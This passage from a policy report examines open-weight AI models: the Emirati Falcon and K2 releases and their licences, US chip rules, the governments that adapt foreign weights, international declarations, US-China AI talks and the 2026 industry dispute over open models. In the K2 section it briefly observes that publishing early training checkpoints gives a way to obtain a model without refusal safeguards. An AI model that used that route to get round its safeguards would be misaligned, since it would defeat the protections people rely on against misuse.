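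TII's later models are much smaller, and it mostly compares them with others of similar size. TII (2026) reported that H1R scored 88.1 percent on a mathematics competition test, against 86.2 percent for a ServiceNow model with twice as many parameters. Alsuwaidi (2026) introduced the still narrower Falcon-Emirati on 6 October as a model that learns the local dialect and culture. The newspaper Al Bayan (2026) covered it the next day, along with a speech-recognition model and one that reads Arabic text in images.

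### What the Falcon licences can enforce

Under TII's first licence for Falcon 40B, businesses owed a 10 percent royalty on revenue from the model above $1 million a year. Developers objected, and within days TII switched to Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. Apache 2.0 is royalty-free, and TII can't revoke it for anyone who follows the terms.

TII released Falcon 180B under its own licence, adapted from Apache 2.0. It charged no royalty but required companies to get separate permission before selling access to the model as a hosted service, much as Mistral now does for Large 4. TII also added an acceptable-use policy that banned illegal uses, harming children, harassment and spreading falsehoods to hurt people. Falcon 2 and Falcon 3 came with a use policy too. TII describes H1R as open-source under the "Falcon TII License". If that licence also limits what people may use the model for, H1R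 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

These terms give TII some power over businesses. If a cloud company sold access to Falcon 180B without permission, TII could learn of it from the company's own advertising and sue. But TII has no record of what a person does with a copy at home, and it can't switch the copy off. The licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack, who is already willing to commit a far worse offence. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, since a computer produces the numbers. If it doesn't, TII might have no claim against a person who got the file from someone else and never accepted the licence.

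### The K2 models

Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) publishes a second family of open models, called K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. In September 2025, the university and G42, the country's main AI company, released a reasoning model called K2 Think. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) points out that it was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A flagship Emirati model therefore depended on a Chinese company's decision to publish Qwen 2.5.

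The university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) then trained a base model, K2-V2, released in December 2025. Its latest release is K2 Horizon, a set of six models published on 3 September 2026. They range from one small enough to run on a watch to one with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). All six are under the Apache 2.0 licence, so IFM has even less legal control over their use than TII has over Falcon 180B.

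IFM also promised to publish the training data and code. KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026) noted that the data was still missing the next day. The November technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and 380 checkpoints (copies of the models saved at different stages of training).

If a treaty required developers to remove hazardous material from their training data, K2 Horizon's openness would let other states search the data themselves. With a model like Kimi K3, they would have to rely on Moonshot's description or test the model. But K2 Horizon's openness would also weaken a requirement to release models with safeguards, because its checkpoints come from every stage of training, including stages before a developer would normally teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A person who wanted a version without safeguards could start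 from one of those checkpoints instead of removing safeguards from the finished model.

### The reasons officials give

Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, told Computer Weekly that she wants the UAE to be a "driver of foundational breakthroughs" and not just a consumer of other countries' technology. She also said that openness supports transparency and collaboration. According to the article, *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*, TII aims to keep skills and intellectual property in the country.

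Officials also talk about Arabic. Aaraj said models trained mainly on English often miss nuance, partly because spoken dialects differ so much from the written standard. TII's Falcon-H1 Arabic, released in January 2026, led the main public ranking of Arabic models. Its 3-billion-parameter version scored 61.87 percent, more than ten points above leading 4-billion-parameter rivals, according to Computer Weekly's *TII’s Falcon-H1 Arabic sets global standard for Arabic AI*.

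Independence is a third reason. Al Bannai connected the October models with the country's freedom to set its own priorities. In WAM's Arabic report on the launch, Eric Xing, IFM's founder and MBZUAI's president, described the UAE as a country that decided to build AI instead of waiting for it to arrive. He also said, in Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), that K2 Horizon was meant to show regulators that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive".

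The UAE's international standing depends on publishing the Falcon models. Few people outside the Gulf would have heard of Falcon 40B if TII hadn't released it. Recruitment probably depends on publication too, since many researchers prefer to work where they can publish. The UAE doesn't need to publish its models to make them work well in Arabic or, as in China and France, to be independent at home.

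The public money is modest by industry standards. In February 2024 TII promised $300 million for a Falcon Foundation to support open-source AI. That is about twice what the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed to AI2, and a tenth or less of what Mistral raised in September 2026. By contrast, the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

Outside analysts put more weight on fear of dependence. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a summary of research and a workshop held in June 2026, says that many governments pursuing AI sovereignty worry about being cut off and seldom discuss cyberattacks or biological weapons. It describes middle powers and emerging economies in general, so it is only indirect evidence about Abu Dhabi's motives. The decision to publish may also not need an explanation specific to the UAE. Chavez counts 50 language-model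 projects backed by governments outside the United States and China, and 43 of them have released weights or plan to.

### What Washington asks for in return for chips

The UAE depends on Nvidia and other American suppliers for advanced AI chips, and for years the US government worried that chips sold there would end up in China. In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation, in which the UAE promised to align its national-security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. Press reports at the time described a preliminary plan to supply the UAE with up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

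The United States loosened its rules again on 10 July 2026. The text, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but waives it for three groups:

- Emirati government agencies.
- Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its cloud business Core42, until 6 April 2027.

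To keep the waiver after April, G42 and Core42 must become American companies or win approval in a case-by-case review of American security and foreign-policy interests. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*.

The rule names neither TII nor MBZUAI. TII may count as a government agency, but the waiver excludes state-owned corporations and organisations that receive government grants, so it may not cover MBZUAI. Either institution could apply for approval.

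The rule does not cover model weights. The American AI Diffusion rule once covered, at least on paper, certain closed weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, as King & Spalding explain. A sufficiently advanced Emirati model would have needed an export licence if G42 had kept it closed, but not if G42 had published it. That control ended with the rest of the Diffusion rule in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

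Worries about weights in Emirati data centres have mostly concerned American models. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, said afterwards that later stages of the deal might involve moving closed weights to the UAE, where they would need protection against theft.

### Could the United States use chips to limit a release?

Washington could probably get Abu Dhabi to hold back a particular model if it cared enough. American officials can raise almost any concern in the review of G42, which has a deadline. The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also shows how a formal condition might work. Even chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Commerce Department could try to write a similar condition that bans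 developers from publishing the weights of models trained on those chips if the models exceed a capability threshold.

But the United States would be asking the UAE to limit open-weight releases, which the US government promotes at home. Washington has more reason to object when Emirati developers build on Chinese models, as they did with K2 Think, but that objection would be about where the models come from rather than how dangerous they are.

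The UAE has leverage too. It carried out air strikes alongside the United States in the war against Iran, and American officials cited that support when they eased the chip rules. The Hindustan Times article also reports that investors including Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national-security adviser who controls G42, agreed in January 2025 to pay $500 million for 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest. An administration with these ties might hesitate to threaten the UAE's chip supply over a model not yet shown to be dangerous.

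If G42 becomes an American company, the UAE's consent would matter less for G42's models. The United States could then apply a domestic release rule to G42 directly, as it could to Meta, but TII and MBZUAI would still answer to the Abu Dhabi government.

### How much Emirati consent matters

K2 Horizon's general ability is good for an open model of its size but far from the best. *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the largest version 31 points on the company's Intelligence Index, against a median of 18 for comparable models. In August, Willison (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with less than a tenth as many parameters, scored 52. The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the two scores may come from different versions of the index.

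K2 Horizon also probably used too little computing power to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With 23 billion active parameters, it would get there only after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 23 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.2 × 10¹³ tokens,

or 72 trillion, more than twice the figure for Mistral Large 4. The computing and size thresholds in China's October draft are further away still. Falcon-Emirati is smaller again. By contrast, the training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would almost certainly have ruled out K2 Horizon, which would pass it after about 7 trillion tokens.

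A threshold for dangerous ability would use tests in areas such as hacking and biology, and general scores only roughly predict results on those tests. A model can be mediocre overall but good at one harmful task. Still, anyone looking for a capable open model to misuse in late 2026 could have found better options than K2 Horizon, so a limit aimed at the most dangerous releases could probably have begun without the UAE.

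That could change quickly, because the UAE is becoming a major host of computing power. The two countries plan a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi (Combs, 2026, *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*), more than three times the size of France's Campus IA. Most of it is for American companies. But if G42 received its reported fifth of 500,000 chips, and each was only as fast as an H100, it would have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. By the figures in Scher and colleagues' draft, these would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations a week at 40 percent of full speed, passing the EU's threshold in three days and 10²⁶ FLOP in four weeks. G42 would still need the researchers and data to turn that power into a frontier model.

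Hosting data centres gives the UAE a different kind of influence from developing models. An agreement that limited training would need inspectors inside Emirati data centres, whoever owned the chips. An agreement on release would depend mainly on the developers, because OpenAI could train a model in Abu Dhabi and publish it from California. The UAE could help by refusing computing power to developers who broke the agreement, but it couldn't stop them from uploading weights they already had.

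## What do other governments want, and what have states agreed in common texts?

Most governments that use open-weight models have no frontier developers of their own. Their developers adapt weights from other countries, as MBZUAI did when it built K2 Think on Qwen. An agreement on release could begin without these governments, because they have no dangerous models to publish. But it would affect what their developers could download, and many of these governments have signed declarations that praise open models. By early December 2026, no such declaration had imposed a duty on anyone who releases weights.

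### Governments that build on other countries' weights

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, adapts foreign models to the languages of Southeast Asia and calls the results SEA-LION. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which it had trained further on more than 100 billion tokens from the region. Earlier versions started from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Xinhua (2026) reported that SEA-LION also runs a chatbot for learners outside Singapore, including in Bangkok, on a learning platform of the Jakarta-based ASEAN Foundation.

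Most of the limits under discussion in 2026 would not have touched this project. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter version took roughly

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The estimated compute used to train Alibaba's model is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below the computing threshold in China's October draft. It is almost seven times the training ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so the treaty would have barred Alibaba from making the model. By the same rule of thumb, Singapore's further training took about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. The draft treaty would permit a run of that size only if American and Chinese inspectors approved it.

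Singapore would lose more from a limit on model release in a later year, such as 2028, if the base model it wanted then was capable enough to cross the threshold. Alibaba could reduce that loss by training small models on the outputs of its closed models and publishing only the small ones.

Several European countries began with Mistral's early models. Poland's digital ministry paid for PLLuM, a family of Polish-language models. Its developers built some versions on Mistral's weights and others on Llama. Research institutes in Greece and Bulgaria built their first national-language models on Mistral 7B. The Greek team moved to Llama for the next generation, and the Bulgarian team moved to Gemma.

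These moves suggest that adopting countries need a choice of suppliers more than they need any particular one. Mistral's decision to stop publishing would have little effect on Greece if other suppliers continued, but if every supplier had to withhold its new base models, Greece would be left with the copies it already had, which would fall further behind each year.

India uses foreign weights while trying to replace them. In January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data out of China. That April the government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bangalore, to build a national model, and promised it computing power. Sarvam's next major release was an adaptation of a Mistral model. In February 2026 the company presented two models it had trained from scratch, and it later published their weights.

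A high threshold would place little burden on India at first, because its own models are well below the frontier. Indian officials might still dislike the principle. India has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five states keep weapons that it denies to everyone else. A fixed ban on powerful open weights could provoke the same complaint if American and Chinese companies kept selling access to closed models above the threshold.

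South Korea has gone furthest in refusing to depend on foreign weights. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete to build a national model, aimed at performing nearly as well as the world's best. In January 2026 the ministry dropped the internet company Naver, which had used part of a Qwen model to process images. The competing teams published their weights.

Unlike Singapore and Greece, South Korea could therefore lose the right to publish a strong model of its own. If the programme meets its goal, South Korea will be one of the likely treaty parties. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, could help it comply. The act sets safety duties for systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as in China's draft.

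### What adopting governments would want in exchange

Stanford FSI expects countries that want AI sovereignty to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some capacity of their own, often a modified open model, in case a supplier cuts them off. US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 strengthened the desire for sovereignty.

How much a government would lose under a release limit depends on what it uses AI for. A "good enough" model can answer questions about tax forms in Polish, and no plausible capability threshold would restrict its release. Defending a power grid against the newest attacks may require a frontier model. If the limit bars developers from publishing that model's weights, the government would have to rent access to a closed model.

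The same Stanford memo raises the possibility that the United States could guarantee access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. Those commitments could include a promise not to publish dangerous weights. But many governments don't trust American guarantees, particularly after June, and a country with nothing Washington wants can do little to enforce one. Governments that put jobs and development first may also see little value in a promise about biological weapons, though a serious attack on infrastructure could change that.

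### What states have written about open models

Governments agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous before they wrote much about open models. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU named "cybersecurity and biotechnology" as areas of particular concern. The signatories included the United States, China, France and the UAE. In Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group that included the United States, France and the UAE, but not China, said it would work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. The group hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contained none.

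The table covers the later texts in date order.

| Text | Did the United States and China both accept it? | Open models | Endorsement, risk or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Yes | Lists "open artificial intelligence models" among digital public goods, if they "do no harm" | Endorsement with a condition |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | China only | Calls for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent", with no reference to weights | Vague endorsement |
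| BRICS leaders' statement on AI, July 2025 | China only; the United States is not a member | Supports open-source cooperation as a way to widen access | Endorsement |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Describes open-source applications as helpful, where appropriate, in spreading AI | Qualified endorsement |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | No negotiated declaration to accept | Open models on the list of topics | Neither endorsement nor duty |
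| APEC ministers' statement, 23 July 2026 | Yes | Encourages support for open-source models with "strong security assurance" | Endorsement with a condition; names misuse of AI as a risk |
| APEC leaders' Shenzhen Outlook, 19 November 2026 | Yes | No mention in its section on innovation | Names misuse of emerging technologies as a risk |

In the Digital Compact, the UN's members also promised to widen access to open models, training data and computing power through partnerships. The condition that a model must "do no harm" could support a limit on release, but the Compact sets no test for harm and names nobody to apply one. The UN Dialogue also grew out of the Compact. The General Assembly provided for the Dialogue's co-chairs to write a summary, so the governments that met in Geneva did not have to agree on anything.

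About sixty countries signed the Paris summit statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice-President Vance had warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. Neither government objected to the word "open" in the statement. A year later, both signed the New Delhi summit text, as did China.

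The most specific wording on open-source models comes from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States, China, South Korea and Singapore. Its ministers met in Chengdu under a Chinese chairman, four days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Their *Digital and AI Ministerial Statement* (2026) encouraged members to support open-source models with strong security assurance "through development and deployment". It also asked members to respect security, data protection and intellectual property. APEC's *High-Level Forum on AI* (2026), from a meeting in the same city a day later, repeated this wording.

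The ministers did not define "strong security assurance". It might mean that a developer should check whether criminals could use a model to attack other people. It might equally mean that the software should be free of flaws and backdoors, as companies already expect of other open-source software. Meeting that standard would protect the person who installs a model, but not the victims of someone who misuses it. Because the ministers linked the phrase to development as well as deployment, a negotiator could cite it to support testing before release. Any member could reply that the statement is voluntary and that APEC recognised its members' "different approaches" to AI policy.

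By November, the leaders' passages on technology no longer included the sentence on open-source models. In APEC's *Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026), the leaders supported "human-centric innovation" and "responsible approaches", and encouraged members to deal with the deliberate misuse of "digital and emerging technologies". The Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), mentions artificial intelligence in that passage. The English version may avoid the term "artificial intelligence" because the Trump administration insists on the term "super intelligence". A separate leaders' statement on technology and jobs, which Xinhua published the next day, doesn't mention open models either.

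ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reported that China had been expected to make AI regulation one of its main themes as host, but that the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to "advance discussions". It also called AI a point of contention between China and the United States. The sentence may have disappeared because of disagreement over AI in general or a wish for a shorter text, so its omission is poor evidence that either government changed its mind about open models.

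States have also written binding rules on AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, obliges its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it that month. The convention has no rule on publishing model weights.

### How much a declaration can prove

A government gives up almost nothing by praising open models in a non-binding text. The praise annoys no important ally and pleases developing countries that want cheap access. Governments that would accept a testing requirement therefore have much the same reasons to sign as governments that would reject one.

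Suppose that half of all governments would accept a duty to test models before release. Suppose also that 95 percent of the willing governments and 98 percent of the unwilling ones would sign a declaration praising open models. The figures are invented, but they show how little a signature can reveal. Once a government has signed, the chance that it would accept the duty is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.98) ≈ 0.49,

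compared with 0.50 before. To change the estimate much, a declaration would have to ask for something that unwilling governments found hard to promise.

The texts' silence about release duties is also weak evidence that governments reject them. There is no public sign that anyone proposed such a duty at these meetings, so nobody had to refuse one. Diplomats also leave subjects out for reasons unrelated to the subjects' merits, especially in bodies such as APEC that work by consensus, where one member can block a sentence.

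The endorsements could still make a ban harder to negotiate. A government that opposed a ban could quote the Digital Compact and accuse the ban's supporters of breaking a promise to poorer countries. That argument would be strongest against a ban on all frontier weights and weak against a requirement to give notice, which would leave access to open models unchanged.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

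Talks between the United States and China matter more, because their developers make most of the models that a limit would cover. President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. American media had listed three AI topics for the meeting: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government confirmed the list, according to Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper in The Wire China. The two governments agreed to hold further talks on AI. Loke and Casper propose joint standards for high-risk open-weight models.

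Xi visited Washington in late September, and the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round of talks in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover autonomous agents out of human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Open-weight models are one obvious route for that spread, though he isn't reported to have named them. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* also quotes China's foreign ministry, which wanted the UN to have the central role in AI governance, even though China had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July.

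The incident channel would help only after something had gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Company reports would miss many attacks with downloaded open-weight models. But once officials have a secure channel, they could also use it to give each other notice of a planned release.

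Bessent came closer to the question of release on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Exchanging methods falls far short of a duty to test, but it would address one obstacle to a testing requirement, which is that states have not agreed whose tests count.

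Both governments could contribute to such an exchange. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, according to The Wire China. It is less clear whether Bessent meant to include open-weight models. The testing framework that the White House showed American companies in August left them out, and "release" can also mean selling access to a closed model.

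Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit and days after Washington tightened its rules on chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks. The Chinese side also announced a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

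At the APEC summit that week, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology but added that "we have to be careful". After meeting Xi the same week, he said they both thought safeguards were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would be, Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

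It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks planned for November. By early December, neither government had announced any agreement on open-weight models. After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that its limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two governments would allow.

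## How could promotion block an agreement on release?

A government that promotes open-weight models also creates opposition to limits on releasing them. Some companies begin to earn money from open weights and lobby against restrictions, and their customers get used to lower prices. Other governments begin to rely on models that no supplier can take away. Many people suspect that a limit would mainly protect the companies that sell closed models. A state that holds back its own models may also lose users and influence to one that keeps publishing. All of these obstacles were visible in Washington in July 2026, in a dispute mainly about whether Americans should use Chinese models.

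### The letter of July 2026

Four days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025, the Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models, and the White House had considered letting American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who did not want to stifle innovation stopped those plans, but some of these officials had since left.

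On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had about 25 signatories that day (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta and Palantir, as well as companies that mostly use AI, such as DoorDash and Spotify. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. Although the letter was about American leadership, the European companies Mistral, SAP and Siemens also signed.

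The signatories argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control at release and nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they opposed prohibition, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure".

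The letter leaves room for some release obligations. Its signatories opposed "premature restrictions" but praised rigorous evaluation and did not reject testing before release. Google signed even though Demis Hassabis, who runs its DeepMind laboratory, had proposed on 14 July that a federally supervised standards body test frontier models before release. Voluntary reviews could later become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

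The letter's call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" would cause negotiators more trouble. A government can wait for evidence that a closed model has caused harm before acting, but if it waits for such evidence about an open-weight model, the weights will already be public.

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

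Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He welcomed proposals to exempt weaker models entirely. He also wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so he was in effect asking for an international requirement to test models before release. He wrote that China might agree because it too has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

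He did not say what should happen to a model that failed. If the government could then stop its release, mandatory testing would become a ban above a capability threshold. The same test would also be harder for open models to pass, because the developer of a closed model could respond to a bad result by monitoring its users more closely, which a developer who publishes the weights can't do.

Amodei and the signatories also disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In cybersecurity the signatories have a reasonable case, since a defender can use a model to find a weakness and repair it first, but the defender's model need not be open. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed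 ones in cyber ability. Defenders with access to the closed models would have had that long to prepare. In biology, Amodei worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years. He wanted tests to settle the question, since neither side could assume the answer.

### What each party stood to gain

Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone who commented on the proposed ban had a business reason to oppose it, though she thought some of the concern was probably genuine.

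| Party | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against restricting open weights, including Chinese ones | Sells chips to everyone who runs a model |
| Microsoft and Google | Signed the letter | Sell access to open models through their cloud services |
| Replit, a maker of AI programming tools | Signed the letter | Wants cheaper models that it can customise |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter, but warned about Chinese models | Sells closed models against cheaper rivals, but may fear officials deciding which models companies can offer |
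| Anthropic | Against a ban, for mandatory testing | Sells closed models against cheaper rivals |

Huang has been frank about Nvidia's interest, telling Axios that "free AI should be great for chips" (quoted in The Indian Express' *'Free AI is great'*). OpenAI and Anthropic are big Nvidia customers but want to depend on it less, partly by making their own chips. Forlini therefore thought companies running open models might eventually become Nvidia's main customers. In August Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where most developers post their weights. It has also invested in Reflection AI, an American company that released its first open-weight model in October, according to The Standard's *Trump intervened in Nvidia reinstatement*.

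Huang also has unusual access to the president. Trump called him at night to consult him on major policy decisions, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal (*How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*, republished by Hindustan Times). At an Oval Office meeting in late 2025, Huang said Trump needed to act against the growing number of state AI laws. Trump signed an executive order against them shortly afterwards.

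Nvidia committed $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom. Huang testified to two House committees on 1 December 2026 that the White House had asked for the donation and that he considered it an honour, according to the Republican chairman Brian Mast, quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in the venture firm 1789 Capital, which signed the July letter. The Journal found that Nvidia had invested in at least a third of the firm's portfolio companies. 1789's spokeswoman said it had discussed only one investment with Nvidia, a funding round for Reflection AI that the two co-led, and that Trump Jr. has no vote on the firm's investments.

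The closed-model companies spend money on politics too. Forlini writes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $26 million to a pro-Trump fund. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI but less than the largest technology companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

None of this proves that money or friendship decided the policy on open weights, which the White House had already set out in July 2025. But an American official who wants to limit release should expect Huang to raise his objections with the president in person.

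### How much the industry won

The companies got much of what they wanted. Senior officials had spent weeks discussing sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After the outcry they dropped these ideas for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

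These restrictions were based on a model's country of origin, so their defeat is weak evidence of how the industry would respond to a rule for every country's most dangerous models. The August exemption of open-weight models from voluntary tests is more relevant, because a treaty might well include testing. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Reuters called the exemption a win for Nvidia and others who did not want more regulatory hurdles for open models.

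Still, the companies are not committed to opposing every obligation. Huang told Congress in a written statement in early December that both open and closed models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*. He did not say who should evaluate the models, or whether a bad result should stop a release. But his wording would make it awkward for Nvidia to oppose testing in principle.

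Huang's influence may not last either, because it depends on one president's regard for him. He already lost his job for eleven days in November. WXXI News reported that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans public hearings after his party takes control of Congress in January.

### The suspicion that limits protect closed-model companies

On 19 July David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly" by revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He was accusing them of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit a company while claiming to serve the public.

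Several news organisations described private lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the companies had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* (2026) reported that they were warning about Chinese open models and wanted government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta. One of Axios' sources claimed that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models.

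All of these accounts rely on unnamed people, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. They also don't directly contradict Amodei, because a company can press for measures against Chinese developers without seeking a ban on all open weights. OpenAI responded publicly that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

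The suspicion would be stronger internationally, because the leading closed-model companies are American and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Officials in Beijing could see a ban on publishing frontier weights as a way to make Moonshot's customers pay OpenAI instead. Winning support for an American proposal would be especially hard if companies funded the body that tested their rivals' models, as Hassabis proposed for the United States.

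But a rule can be necessary even if it makes its supporters richer. One way to check for capture is to see whether the supporters would have to follow the rule themselves. Amodei's tests would apply to Anthropic's models, which are among the most capable. The Information reported that some competitors wanted the government to concentrate its reviews on Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests the tests would be a burden. A ban on open weights alone would fail this check, because it would place almost no burden on the closed-model companies.

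Some supporters of open weights accept that a government might have to block a release. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, warns in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy could protect those laboratories without making anyone safer. But he would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition is hard for one country to meet alone, because people could download a similar model from elsewhere. An international agreement would make it easier to meet.

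### Higher costs for users

Price is the main reason many businesses use Chinese open-weight models. In the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, Chinese laboratories accounted for 73 percent of the tokens that OpenRouter handled and American ones for 19 percent, according to CNBC figures relayed in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. OpenRouter also reported that paid tokens rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November while spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83 percent. Those figures don't separate open models from closed ones.

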